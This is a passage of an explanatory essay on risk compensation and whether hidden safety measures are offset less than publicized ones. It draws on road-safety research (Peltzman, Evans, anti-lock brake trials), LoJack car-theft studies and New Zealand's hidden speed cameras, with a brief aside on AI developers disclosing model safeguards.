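# Whether hidden safeguards provoke less risk compensation than publicized ones

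## Risk compensation and the argument for hiding a safeguard

Risk compensation means taking more risk in response to a perceived gain in safety. A driver who trusts new brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, and a hiker who expects a quick rescue may set out in worse weather. In a 2000 review, James Hedlund describes it as the hypothesis that people "use up" the additional safety through riskier actions. The offset is the share of a safeguard's expected benefit that is lost this way.

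If people respond to the safety they perceive, a safeguard might work better when they don't know about it. Here, a safeguard is hidden when its existence, workings or activation is not apparent to the person whose behaviour is in question, and publicized when that person has heard about it or can readily notice it. Most drivers don't know whether their car doors contain steel beams, for example, but seat belts are obvious. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice when they decide how much to tell business and individual users about the safeguards in their models. The idea and most of the theory behind it come from road safety.

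### Peltzman's claim about car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s the US government began to require safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windshield, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such devices. The economist Sam Peltzman compared that figure with the death rates in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) and concluded that the offset was "virtually complete". The result he put forward most confidently was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

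Peltzman applied price theory to driving. Drivers want what he called driving intensity (speed, thrills, a certain carelessness), but it raises their chance of being killed. A safety device reduces that added risk, and drivers who didn't change how they drove would keep the whole safety gain. But people tend to buy more of something when its price falls, and Peltzman reasoned that drivers would likewise drive harder when doing so became less dangerous, losing some of the gain. Vrolix (2006) points out in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* that the model does not determine how much they lose. Drivers may well end up safer than they were without the device, though less safe than the engineers promised.

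The claim of a complete offset therefore rested on the data. Peltzman used American accident figures from 1947 to 1972. He estimated how deaths had varied with income, alcohol, speed, the share of young drivers and a few other variables before regulation, projected that relationship forward, and compared the projection with what happened. Total deaths roughly matched the projection. He also found signs that fewer car occupants had died than projected, while more pedestrians had died and there had been more nonfatal accidents. One would expect this pattern if better-protected drivers had become more aggressive.

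Leon Robertson (1977) challenged Peltzman's statistics in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, arguing that Peltzman had combined death rates that should have been kept separate and had used poor proxies. When Robertson accounted separately for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and dropped the distorting proxies, regulation appeared to have reduced deaths, and he saw no evidence of riskier driving in the regulated cars. Robert Crandall and John Graham reran the analysis in 1984 with data up to 1981 and more control variables. According to Vrolix, they found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved inside the cars.

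Peltzman has since called his study "a primitive piece of work". In the same interview, Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute the size of the response in particular cases. Robertson may be an exception, since he found no riskier driving at all. Peltzman's colleague Randall Kroszner, writing in Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, says that seat belts saved lives but that more reckless driving offset part of the benefit.

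Another objection matters more for hidden safeguards than the dispute over regressions. Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher, noted in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) that drivers could barely see most of the standards Peltzman studied. Few people probably sped up because their steering column would collapse properly in a crash. Those who argue for hiding safeguards share Peltzman's worry about risk compensation, but they also assume that people compensate less for safeguards they don't notice, which gives them a reason to doubt his headline result.

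### Risk homeostasis and the partial offset

Risk homeostasis is a stronger claim, due mainly to the psychologist Gerald Wilde. It holds that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until the risk they experience matches it, so that in the long run they fully offset the benefit of a safeguard. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares the process to a thermostat. Opening a window makes the heating work harder, but only resetting the dial changes the average temperature. On this view, better brakes and wider lanes cannot lower the accident rate per hour on the road for long, because they do not change how much risk people are willing to accept. Programmes that reward people for accident-free work might lower accident rates by reducing the risk people will accept.

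Wilde's favourite evidence includes Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to the right. Serious accidents fell sharply at first, presumably because people were nervous, then returned to their earlier trend as drivers discovered that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared.

The Swedish story is good evidence that drivers respond to perceived danger, but weak evidence that they have a fixed target level of risk, and most of the other data count against such a target. Evans (2004) reports in *Measures to improve traffic safety* that the American death rate per unit of distance was over 1,400 percent higher in 1921 than in 2002, and that deaths per vehicle differ between countries by more than a factor of 100. Wilde's theory concerns risk per unit of time, so figures per kilometre or per vehicle do not refute it directly. But Evans argued in his 1991 chapter that no reasonable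 conversion from distance to time could bring gaps of this kind close to zero.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023), Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues sent experimenters into the streets of Paris in 2021 to ask more than 4,500 pedestrians for directions, sometimes wearing a surgical mask and sometimes not. Pedestrians stood between 1 and 4 centimetres closer to a masked stranger. The researchers then put their results into a model of contagion with assumptions unfavourable to the mask, namely that it would only halve the risk and that people would come 15 centimetres closer because of it. Even under these assumptions, the reduced distance never offset all of the mask's protection.

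Economics also gives a reason to expect a partial offset. Extra safety that people did nothing to obtain is like extra income, and they will usually give up some of it for speed or convenience and keep the rest.

### Evans's equation

Evans proposed a simple way to record the size of the response. Take the change in safety that engineers would expect if everybody behaved as before, and compare it with the change that actually follows:

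actual safety change = (1 + *f*) × expected safety change

The feedback parameter *f* measures how users respond. The table shows the equation's results for a measure that should cut deaths by 10 percent, using a sample value from each range of *f*.

| Range of *f* | What happens | Sample value | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Safety improves more than expected | 0.2 | 12% fewer |
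| 0 | Safety improves exactly as expected | 0 | 10% fewer |
| Between 0 and −1 | Safety improves less than expected | −0.4 | 6% fewer |
| −1 | The measure has no effect | −1 | No change |
| Below −1 | The measure backfires | −1.5 | 5% more |

Evans found road examples for every row, though some are doubtful. Laws that make drivers wear seat belts may belong in the top row. He estimated their *f* at between −0.1 and 0.2 and thought it was more likely to be positive than negative, perhaps because buckling up reminds people that they could crash. His example for *f* = 0 was the beams in car doors. He doubted that any measure people know about could have an *f* of exactly zero, since people respond at least a little to almost everything they notice.

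Risk compensation usually falls in the middle of the scale. In one experiment that Evans describes, drivers waited at a junction and chose the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. When they were allowed to use the car's full acceleration, which gave them an extra half second of safety margin, they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. They therefore gave up roughly three quarters of the extra margin, an *f* of about −0.74. Evans placed traffic signals at −1 because a study had found that new signals changed the kinds of crashes at a junction but not the number. Painted pedestrian crossings backfired. In a five-year comparison of 400 marked and 400 unmarked crossings, cars hit about twice as many people at the marked ones, relative to how many used them. Evans suspected that the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behavior did not justify.

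Under this equation, a hidden measure could prevent more deaths than a visible one with a larger expected effect. Suppose a visible measure is expected to cut deaths by 10 percent and has an *f* of −0.4. It actually cuts them by 0.6 × 10, or 6 percent. A second measure is expected to cut deaths by only 7 percent, but nobody notices it, so its *f* is 0 and it cuts them by the full 7 percent.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. The two measures break even when the visible one has an *f* of −0.3, a 30 percent offset, and the visible one does better if its offset is smaller. For a single measure that could be either hidden or publicized, the gain from hiding it is the size of the offset, which in this example is 4 percentage points. If publicity would make people more careful, hiding the measure would save fewer lives. With Evans's range for seat-belt laws, a measure that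 would deliver 10 percent if it could be hidden would deliver between 9 and 12 percent in full view, so hiding it would gain at most 1 percentage point and could lose 2.

The value of *f* depends on whose deaths one counts, since a device can protect drivers while leading them to drive in ways that kill more pedestrians. Evans also insisted that one can find *f* only by measuring it after a safeguard is in place, usually with great difficulty, so anyone deciding whether to announce a new safeguard has to guess its value.

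### Hedlund's four conditions

Researchers have some idea of when people compensate, so the guess can be informed. The classic source is Hedlund's lecture, whose four conditions Vrolix restates as follows.

- **Visibility.** People are unlikely to compensate for a measure they do not easily notice. They notice most readily when it changes how the vehicle performs, as better brakes and studded tyres do.
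- **Effect.** The measure has to affect them in some way, by making the task easier, for instance, or by making them feel safer.
- **Motivation.** They must have something to gain from behaving differently, such as a shorter journey.
- **Control.** They must be free to change what they do. Drivers mostly are, because the police enforce few traffic laws rigorously.

Hiding a safeguard affects the first condition and, to some extent, the second. If either of the other two is missing, people will not compensate much even if the safeguard is widely publicized, so hiding it gains nothing. For example, a worker whose machine sets the pace cannot respond to a new guard rail by working faster.

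The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik later drew up a longer list, which Vrolix also reports. It begins with how easily people notice a measure, and it also says that people respond more to measures that prevent accidents than to those that reduce injuries. This narrows the case for secrecy considerably. A padded dashboard makes no difference to driving until there is a crash, and Evans found little evidence of any important response to such protections, even highly visible ones. The best candidates for hiding are safeguards that prevent accidents, but these are often the hardest to hide because people can feel them working.

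### The argument for hiding, premise by premise

The case for secrecy has been in circulation for some time. In 1982 the psychologist Klebelsberg distinguished objective safety, the safety that actually exists, from subjective safety, the safety people experience, and argued that traffic becomes safer when the first rises and the second does not keep up. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* makes the same point with an example: better brakes invite people to drive faster, and a shatterproof windscreen does not. Farnam Street's *When Safety Proves Dangerous*, written for a general audience, turns this into advice and recommends that safety changes go as unnoticed as possible. It does not ask what that might cost. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

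1. People offset a safeguard only in so far as they perceive themselves to be safer.
2. A hidden safeguard leaves their perceived safety unchanged.
3. So they do not offset a hidden safeguard.
4. Hiding the safeguard costs nothing that outweighs the gain.

If all four are true, one should hide the safeguard.

Premise 1 has considerable support. Evans imagines two cars, one that nothing can damage and one wired with dynamite that will explode at the slightest impact. People would drive them differently, even if the cars were identical and the drivers only believed they differed. The mask study also supports the premise. In its laboratory half, 64 people approached virtual characters and chose a comfortable distance for talking. They came 12 to 18 percent closer when the character wore a mask, and Aranguren and colleagues found that the more the mask lowered a person's estimate of the risk,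 the closer that person came. For someone whose estimate did not change, their model predicted no credible change in distance. The premise predicts this pattern, though the evidence is a correlation in a small group whose beliefs the researchers did not assign.

The premise would be false if people took more risk without feeling any safer. Gamble and Walker (2016) report something close to this in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*. Participants wore an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, and the researchers described the headgear only as a mount. The helmet group scored higher on laboratory measures of risk taking, although the tasks involved no danger that a helmet could reduce. The researchers suggest that the helmet unconsciously reminded participants of safety. This is a single laboratory study, and its participants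 could see and feel the helmet, so it provides little evidence about a beam sealed inside a door. It does suggest that hiding an object's purpose may not be enough to prevent risk compensation if the object stays in view.

People may also be responding to something other than safety. A driver with better brakes could go faster because the car is more fun, without thinking about risk. Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" for this reason, since *f* shows that users responded but not why. If performance drives the response, users can respond to a safeguard that no manual mentions.

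**Premise 2** fails if people find out, and they can do so gradually from experience as well as from an announcement. In Wilde's theory, the accident rate itself affects perceived risk, so a hidden safeguard that worked would eventually make the world look safer, and people would become less careful. This seems far-fetched for road deaths. By Evans's figures, American drivers covering 25,000 kilometres a year would average one driver death per 7,000 or so years of driving, so drivers would learn little from a change in those odds. The feedback could be quick where mishaps are frequent and users see them.

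Hidden safeguards could more plausibly lead to risk compensation by preventing near misses. The Finnish psychologist Heikki Summala described how a driver who gets round a bend without trouble takes this as proof that the speed was safe, and goes a little faster next time. A frightening skid would normally interrupt this process. If a hidden device prevents the skid, the driver's speed can keep rising even though nobody has mentioned the device. This is an inference from Summala's account that he did not test, but it means that drivers could feel safer because the safeguard is both hidden and effective. The argument for hiding a safeguard is also weaker if people already assume they have the protection, because hiding it would not stop them from feeling protected.

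**Premise 3** follows from the first two, and Evans knew of no safety change invisible to road users that had produced a measurable response. But the inference covers only people who don't know about the safeguard. Somebody designed it, and somebody else probably approved or insured it. If those people take fewer precautions because they know it is there, they will offset at least part of its benefit.

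Premise 4 is the least examined of the four, and in many cases the least plausible. Some safeguards only work if people know how to use them, and others are dangerous to people who misjudge their limits. Issues in Science and Technology's *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* gives the example of early adaptive cruise control, which slowed the car for slower traffic ahead but did not react to stopped vehicles. A driver who had only seen it slow for moving traffic could wrongly expect it to brake for a stopped car. Publicity can also do good in itself, for example if seat belts remind drivers that they might crash. Secrecy may also wrong people, or make them trust an institution less, even when it keeps them safer.

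A case from medicine shows that it can be hard to tell whether risk compensation favors hiding a safeguard or disclosing it. Search engines could in principle detect early signs of illness in what people type. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* warns that if companies disclosed such screening, users might assume the engine would catch any illness and put off seeing a doctor. Yet only around 16 percent of users had searched for their symptoms before diagnosis, so the engine would have little to detect for most people. Although this could seem a reason to keep the screening secret, the article suggests that a screening service may need to alert users when it cannot screen them.

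## What can be hidden, and from whom

Whoever is in charge of a safeguard can usually disclose some facts about it and conceal others. For most safeguards, there are five such facts: that it exists, how it works, where it applies, when it has activated and how effective it is. A shopkeeper might put a warning sign in the window but fit a silent alarm, so that burglars know the alarm exists but not when it has called the police. One safeguard in Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, also activated without notifying the user.

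Risk compensation probably depends most on whether people know a safeguard exists and how well they think it works. People who have heard of airbags can feel safer without knowing what sets them off or where they are in the car, and how much safer they feel depends on how effective they think airbags are. A burglar cares more about where a shop's alarm is and how it works, because those details show how to get around it. If everyone overrates the alarm, burglars may stay away, but staff may also stop checking the back door.

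People may not know about a safeguard because it is secret, unadvertised, or easy to miss. If it is secret, somebody withholds the information even from those who ask, whereas a company will usually answer questions about a feature it merely doesn't advertise. A fact with low salience is available but noticed by few people, like a paragraph deep in an owner's manual. People who don't know about a safeguard should behave the same way whatever the reason, but a secret can leak, and people may resent that someone kept it from them. The steel beams in car doors are unnoticed rather than secret. If drivers don't respond to them, that is a reason to leave such features out of advertisements, but hardly a reason to conceal them from anyone who asks.

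A safeguard can be hidden from some people and known to others. A company can show one to an outside auditor without telling its customers. LoJack, an American system for recovering stolen cars, uses a small radio transmitter hidden in the car, which the police switch on remotely after the owner reports a theft. The dealer who installs it and the buyer both know about it. Insurers also have to know if they are to give the discount that Massachusetts requires. The thief doesn't know, and sometimes a later owner doesn't either. Ayres (2007), in *Freakonomics of car theft*, describes riding with the police in New Haven as they tracked a stolen LoJack car to the home of the owner's cousin. The owner had bought the car used, without learning about the transmitter, and had arranged the theft to claim the insurance.

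### Offset and evasion

A company might have separate reasons to hide a tracker from owners and from thieves. Owners who know about it might become careless. Cook and MacDonald (2011), in *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime*, imagine a driver choosing between a secure garage and a dark alley. If she has insurance and the police will probably recover the car, she bears only part of the cost of a theft and has less reason to use the garage. A tracker makes recovery even more likely, so it could make her more willing to park in the alley. This would be risk compensation, and the extra thefts would offset part of the tracker's benefit.

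A thief who knows about the tracker doesn't feel protected by it. He may rip it out or choose a different car. This is evasion, which means changing behaviour to get round a safeguard.

Evidence about evasion does not show how large the offset is. A researcher could measure the offset by checking whether owners who know they have a tracker park in different places, or lock their cars less often, than owners who have one without knowing it. Measuring evasion would mean comparing what thieves do when they can tell which cars have trackers with what they do when they can't.

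The two problems also call for different kinds of hiding. Ideally, owners who might become careless wouldn't know that the tracker exists. But it helps deter thieves if they know that trackers are common in the area, as long as they can't tell which cars have one. An argument for hiding a safeguard's location from an adversary may therefore also be an argument for publicizing its existence.

### LoJack and the thieves

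The main study of LoJack, *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998), is about thieves. Each new market needed an agreement with the local police, so LoJack spread city by city, starting in Massachusetts in 1986 and reaching 12 markets by the end of 1994. The study used this staggered arrival to estimate LoJack's effect on car theft. According to lecture slides in the University of Notre Dame's *Lojack*, the data covered 57 cities of more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994 and included local economic conditions, policing and the age of the population.

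Car theft fell sharply where LoJack became available, while other crimes hardly changed. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the study, reports that since the system arrived, theft rates had fallen by 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach. These are simple declines over time, and LoJack may not have caused all of them. Every three LoJacks in a central city prevented about one theft a year, by the study's estimate.

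This is a surprisingly large effect, since only about 2 percent of cars had a LoJack five years after it entered an area. The device did not even make its own car less likely to be stolen, because nothing on the outside gave it away. But professional thieves steal many cars, and a small risk on each one adds up. If 3 percent of cars have LoJack and a thief cannot tell which, the chance that he takes at least one of them in *n* thefts is

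1 − 0.97ⁿ

or 78 percent for 50 cars and 95 percent for 100. Taking one was a serious mistake. The police recovered 95 percent of stolen cars with LoJack, compared with roughly 60 percent of all stolen cars, and they made arrests three times as often. The signal could also lead them to chop shops, where criminals dismantle stolen cars for parts. In Los Angeles alone LoJack led to the break-up of 53.

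By the study's estimate, less than 10 percent of the total benefit went to the buyer and the buyer's insurer. The rest went to people who hadn't paid for the safeguard, because thieves' uncertainty protected their cars too.

The cities that got LoJack were larger than average and had about 50 percent more car thefts per resident, so they might have differed in other ways too. But other crimes barely changed, which makes a general fall in crime an unlikely explanation, and I think the case for deterrence is fairly strong. The study is much less informative about owners, because so few cars had LoJack that even a large change in where their owners parked would hardly affect a city's theft rate.

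In Mexico, thieves could tell which cars had LoJack. From 2001, Ford fitted it free to certain new models in four states, and its distributors advertised which ones. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) compared thefts before and after, using insurers' records from 1999 to 2004. The protected cars' risk of theft fell by 48 percent, which meant about 119 fewer thefts a year. But thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without LoJack, which offset 18 percent of the reduction. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear sign that thieves had switched to other models.

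Publicity therefore gave Mexican buyers, unlike American buyers, a car that thieves tended to avoid, though it left drivers in other states somewhat worse off. Thieves could learn from the advertisements which cars to leave alone, but the transmitter was still hard to find inside the car.

*Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro 2008), an earlier draft, explains why LoJack cars normally carry no sticker. The company sells recovery of stolen cars, and a thief who knows about the transmitter may take steps to prevent it. The draft also reports that coverage among the Ford models fell from 100 percent when the cars were new to 40 percent after three years, presumably because owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the service after the first. The effect on theft stayed roughly constant. Thieves could not tell which owners had stopped paying, and a 40 percent chance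 that a car had a working tracker may have been enough to deter them.

### New Zealand's hidden speed cameras

New Zealand began using speed cameras in 1993 and made them easy to see. According to the Controller and Auditor-General's *Bringing Down the Road Toll* (2002), the rules required a sign at the start of each site and a camera vehicle visible from at least 50 metres away. The police noticed that drivers sped up again after leaving a site. Drivers could avoid a fine this way because the police could not run two cameras in one site at the same time.

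Slowing down for a speed camera and then speeding up, sometimes called kangaroo driving, is a form of evasion that depends on knowing where the camera is. *The effectiveness of fixed speed cameras on Iranian taxi drivers* found less kangaroo driving around clustered cameras than around single ones.

In mid-1997 the police in one region, Midland, began hiding their speed cameras on roads with a 100 km/h limit. The rest of the country kept visible cameras and served as the comparison. *Hidden speed camera trial evaluation report* describes a month of publicity before the hidden cameras went into use, so drivers could know that there were hidden cameras without knowing where they were.

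The Controller and Auditor-General gives these results for the two years to June 1999:

| Measure on open roads | Change |
|---|---|
| Average speed | 1.3 km/h lower |
| Speed that 15% of drivers exceed | 4.3 km/h lower |
| Crashes | 11% fewer |
| Casualties | 19% fewer |

The fastest drivers seem to have slowed down the most. Casualties fell by more than crashes did, as expected if the remaining crashes happened at lower speeds. Visible cameras had mainly reduced speeds and crashes near their sites. *The relative effectiveness of a hidden versus a visible speed camera programme* (Keall, Povey and Frith, 2001) found that hidden cameras had a more general effect on all roads in the first year. A review in 2000 estimated that hiding cameras on open roads throughout the country could prevent about 30 deaths and 570 injuries a year, but the government rejected a proposal to do so.

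It is harder to say how much of this came from concealment itself. The police issued four times as many speeding tickets in the trial area, and a follow-up paper, *Further results from a trial comparing a hidden speed camera programme*, concludes that one cannot separate the effect of concealment from the effect of the extra tickets. This doesn't matter much to a government choosing between the two policies, because the extra tickets were an expected result of hiding the cameras, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know whether uncertainty alone makes people more careful.

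The trial measured deterrence, not risk compensation. Drivers slow down for a camera because they fear a fine, and few are likely to take more risks because a camera makes them feel safe. The trial also had no group that was unaware of the safeguard. Drivers everywhere in New Zealand could know about speed cameras, and the groups differed in whether drivers could see them. Some people may have compensated in other ways, for instance by crossing the road less carefully once traffic was slower. The crash figures would include any such effect, but they don't show its size.

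Global Road Safety Partnership's *Use of marked vs unmarked road policing vehicles* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that highly visible enforcement reduces speeding locally at least as much as covert enforcement does, but that covert enforcement works better over a wider area. A signed camera therefore makes sense where the danger is a single sharp bend. New Zealand now puts signs at all its fixed cameras, and AutoTrader's *NZTA now controls the speed camera network* reports that average compliance with the limit rose from 57 to 98 percent at ten new camera sites. The country's mobile cameras can operate anywhere and at any time.

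It can also help to hide where enforcement takes place but let drivers know when they have been caught. The Global Road Safety Partnership cites a study that compared visible enforcement with covert enforcement that gave drivers either immediate or delayed feedback. Covert enforcement reduced speeding most when the police stopped offenders at once. A driver who isn't notified for weeks can keep speeding in the meantime.

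### Safeguards that need people to know about them

Some safeguards work only if the people they protect know about them. A seat belt does nothing until somebody fastens it, and an ordinary car lock is useless if the owner leaves the key in the ignition. An immobilizer, however, automatically prevents the engine from starting unless the key contains the right microchip, and it would work just as well for an owner who had never heard of it. Cook and MacDonald report that 86 percent of new American cars had one by about 2009, up from fewer than 5 percent in 1989. In principle, then, carmakers could hide from owners some theft protection that once required the owners' help.

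*LoJack Corporation*, a company history, notes that drivers with LoJack had no switches, buttons or codes to deal with and only had to report a theft to the police. The police would activate the device after an ordinary report, so an American owner could benefit without knowing it was there. In Mexico the owner had to call LoJack, and someone who bought a used Ford there without knowing about the transmitter might never make the call.

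A deterrent works only if the people it is meant to deter know about it. If the Midland police had hidden their cameras and told nobody, drivers would have had no reason to slow down until the first tickets arrived. The cameras might also protect some of those drivers, but hiding the cameras from them to prevent risk compensation would have removed the deterrent.

A safeguard whose existence is secret can't rely on the protected person's help or on deterrence. The secret also may not last. For example, a thief discovers an immobilizer the first time the engine won't start.

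## Evidence from cars and roads

In his 1991 chapter, Evans reviewed 24 comparisons between the expected and actual effects of changes affecting road safety. Some of the changes, such as studded tyres, should have made driving safer, while others, such as the switch to smaller cars, should have made it more dangerous. He thought the evidence was too uncertain to give most of them a value of *f*, so he only placed each one in a range, and he conceded that a few could arguably be moved to an adjacent range.

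Even so, he saw a pattern. When drivers can readily feel a change, as with better brakes, headlights or grip, they tend to use some of the improvement to drive faster or more comfortably, and safety improves less than expected. They respond little if at all to a change that only reduces injury in a crash, even when it is highly visible. He found no measurable response to any invisible change.

Seat belts and motorcycle helmets are visible safeguards that reduce injury but don't prevent crashes. When some American states repealed their helmet laws, deaths rose about as much as expected from the fall in helmet use. If riders had been taking more risks because they wore helmets, they should have ridden more carefully without them, and deaths should have risen less. On a test track, drivers did not systematically change their speed when they switched between wearing a seat belt and not wearing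 one.

A helmet is obvious to its wearer, so visibility alone does not produce risk compensation. Evans's explanation is that people respond more to how likely a bad outcome is than to how bad it would be. The prospect of a $20 fine does more to control speed than the risk of death, because death on any given trip is so unlikely. A seat belt makes a difference only in a crash, which is also unlikely, whereas a driver can feel better brakes at every junction.

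This makes Evans's finding about invisible changes harder to interpret. His example is the steel beams in car doors, which are invisible but also do nothing until a crash. Drivers might ignore them even if every advertisement mentioned them. The table separates being invisible from having no effect before a crash.

| | Helps prevent crashes | Only reduces injury in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| **Drivers notice it** | Studded tyres, anti-lock brakes: often a partial offset | Seat belts, helmets: little response |
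| **Drivers don't notice it** | Very little evidence | Door beams: no known response |

The case for hiding safeguards depends mostly on how drivers respond to crash-preventing devices they don't know about (the bottom left cell). Hiding such a device has a benefit if drivers offset it by taking more risks only when they know about it. Most road studies are about crash-preventing devices that drivers know about (the cell above).

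### Tyres and acceleration

Studded tyres grip better on ice, and drivers can feel the difference. Rumar, Berggrund and colleagues (1976), in *Driver reaction to a technical measure*, unobtrusively measured how fast Swedish drivers took a curve with and without them. Drivers with studs went faster, but not fast enough to use up the extra grip, so on average they still had a larger margin against skidding. *Studded and unstudded vehicle speeds* found only slight differences in speed. Drivers who fit studded tyres may be more cautious to begin with, which would hide some of their response to the extra grip.

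A Finnish field test avoided part of this problem by following drivers who changed to unstudded winter tyres. According to Finncontact (1995), they drove somewhat more carefully than the control group on slippery roads, but 5 to 6 km/h faster on motorways in good conditions. They kept to the same trips, times and routes as before. If they had simply felt less safe without studs, they should have slowed down everywhere. They seem more likely to have been responding to how the car handled on each surface.

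Bjoernskau (1994), in *Hypotheses on risk compensation*, distinguishes decisions people make before a trip, decisions they make during it, and unconscious adjustments of speed or attention. The Finnish drivers seem to have changed nothing before setting out. If much of their adjustment was unconscious, it may have depended little on what anyone had told them about their tyres.

The junction experiment in which drivers used up 0.37 of an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin has the advantage of comparing the same drivers at both acceleration settings. Evans and a colleague ran it on two private roads that met at a right angle, with the oncoming car at a constant speed. They alternated the waiting car between its normal acceleration and a restricted setting. Before each series of trials, the driver made several standing starts to get used to the car, and these were enough for drivers to learn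 how quickly it could accelerate and to act on that.

### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the car can still be steered and generally stops in a shorter distance on wet roads. One researcher predicted from German crash data that severe crashes would fall by 10 to 15 percent if every car had anti-lock brakes.

The best test of that prediction took place in Munich, where researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with and without anti-lock brakes. Random assignment matters because riskier drivers may have chosen to buy the brakes, which could explain why German insurers had found more crashes among cars that had them. According to *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, the researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, then studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They were testing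 the prediction of risk homeostasis that the brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run.

Some types of crash became less common and others more common, and the total did not change. If every crash is counted equally, *f* was about −1. But the extra crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so Evans concluded that the brakes had reduced harm, though by less than expected. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions. Evans mentions that drivers reduced their caution on snow and ice by more than the brakes justified.

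Other studies suggest how drivers use the extra safety margin. In *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), researchers filmed 213 taxis on their way to Oslo airport and gave the drivers a questionnaire on arrival. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front more closely than those without, but did not go faster, possibly because the traffic was too dense. The researchers took this as support for the idea that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for those that reduce injuries. In a test-track study described in Issues in Science and Technology, drivers who had practised with anti-lock brakes on wet surfaces drove slightly faster, and their emergency stopping distance was no shorter than with standard brakes.

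Some evidence points the other way. NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, lent people instrumented cars for two months, one with anti-lock brakes and one without, and found no significant effect on any measure of how they drove. But American crash data were as puzzling as Munich's. In another report, NHTSA describes an apparent increase in single-vehicle crashes that almost completely offset the brakes' advantage.

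Risk compensation may be only part of the reason why anti-lock brakes reduced accidents less than expected. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found an increase in accidents among older men and women driving cars with the brakes, and concluded that a significant part of the driving population was missing out on the benefits even when they knew about the system. One possible explanation was that younger men are physically better able to brake hard. Drivers who cannot use the brakes properly lose the benefit even if they take no extra risks.

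Anti-lock brakes would also be hard to hide, because the pedal vibrates when they activate. Issues in Science and Technology mentions a police officer who felt the unfamiliar vibration during a high-speed chase and took his foot off the brake. If someone had explained the vibration to him beforehand, he might have avoided one of the first accidents involving the system.

The Munich trial is still the strongest road evidence of a large offset, because it used random assignment and counted real crashes. But it only compared drivers who had antilock brakes with drivers who didn't. Measuring the effect of secrecy would have required a third group that had the brakes without knowing it.

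### Painted crosswalks

Evans's clearest example of a safety measure that backfired is much weaker evidence of risk compensation than he believed. It comes from a comparison of San Diego crosswalks that Bruce Herms published in 1972. Cars hit 177 pedestrians at marked crosswalks, killing 18, and 31 at unmarked ones, killing 3. Adjusting for the number of people crossing reduces the gap to the twofold difference already mentioned. Herms warned that paint could give pedestrians a "false sense of security", and traffic engineers have repeated the phrase ever since. But Streetsblog USA's *Traffic engineers still rely on a flawed 1970s study to refuse crosswalks* (2016) points out that Herms never studied why pedestrians behaved as they did.

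Zegeer, Stewart and Huang (2000), in *Safety Effects of Marked vs Unmarked Crosswalks at Uncontrolled Locations*, repeated the comparison with 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked crosswalks in 30 American cities, none of them with traffic lights or stop signs on the main road. Markings made no significant difference to pedestrian crash rates on two-lane roads or on wider roads with light traffic. On busy roads with at least three lanes, marked crosswalks had higher crash rates. When these roads had more than 15,000 vehicles a day and no raised median, there were 1.37 pedestrian crashes per million crossings at marked sites and 0.28 at unmarked ones.

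Overconfident pedestrians are one possible explanation, but there are at least three others:

- **Hidden cars.** A driver in one lane stops for a pedestrian, and a car in the next lane hits the pedestrian as he or she steps out from in front of the stopped car. This accounted for 33 of the 188 crashes at marked crossings and none of the 41 at unmarked ones. It can happen only if some drivers do stop.
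- **Who crosses there.** On multi-lane roads, 81 percent of the pedestrians over 64 used the marked crossing. Older people walk more slowly and find it harder to judge the speed of traffic. Paint may also attract vulnerable people who would otherwise have walked to the nearest traffic light.
- **Drivers who don't yield.** The police attributed about 42 percent of the crashes at marked crossings to a motorist who failed to give way.

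The first of these is compatible with some risk compensation. Zegeer and colleagues note that pedestrians may look less carefully for a second car once the first has stopped for them.

Direct observation provides little evidence that painted crosswalks give pedestrians a false sense of security. The Federal Highway Administration's *Pedestrian Crosswalk Case Studies* describes a before-and-after study of 11 intersections in four cities. After the cities painted the crosswalks, observers found no significant change in how often drivers yielded or how often pedestrians forced a car to slow down. Zegeer and colleagues add that pedestrians looked for traffic slightly more than before. But the streets had two or three lanes, so the study is weak evidence about the wide, busy roads where the paint seems to do harm. Observers also can't see what a pedestrian expects a driver to do.

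In another of Evans's examples, Israel made its green lights blink for the last two or three seconds to warn drivers that yellow was coming, and crashes increased. Researchers who filmed the junctions concluded that the blinking put drivers under more pressure to decide and gave them more opportunity for error. Some drivers decided early to go, then changed their minds and stopped, and the car behind ran into them. Evans also suspected that drivers were using the warning to get through before the light changed. If he was right, they were taking advantage of new information, whether or not they felt any safer.

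### Electronic stability control

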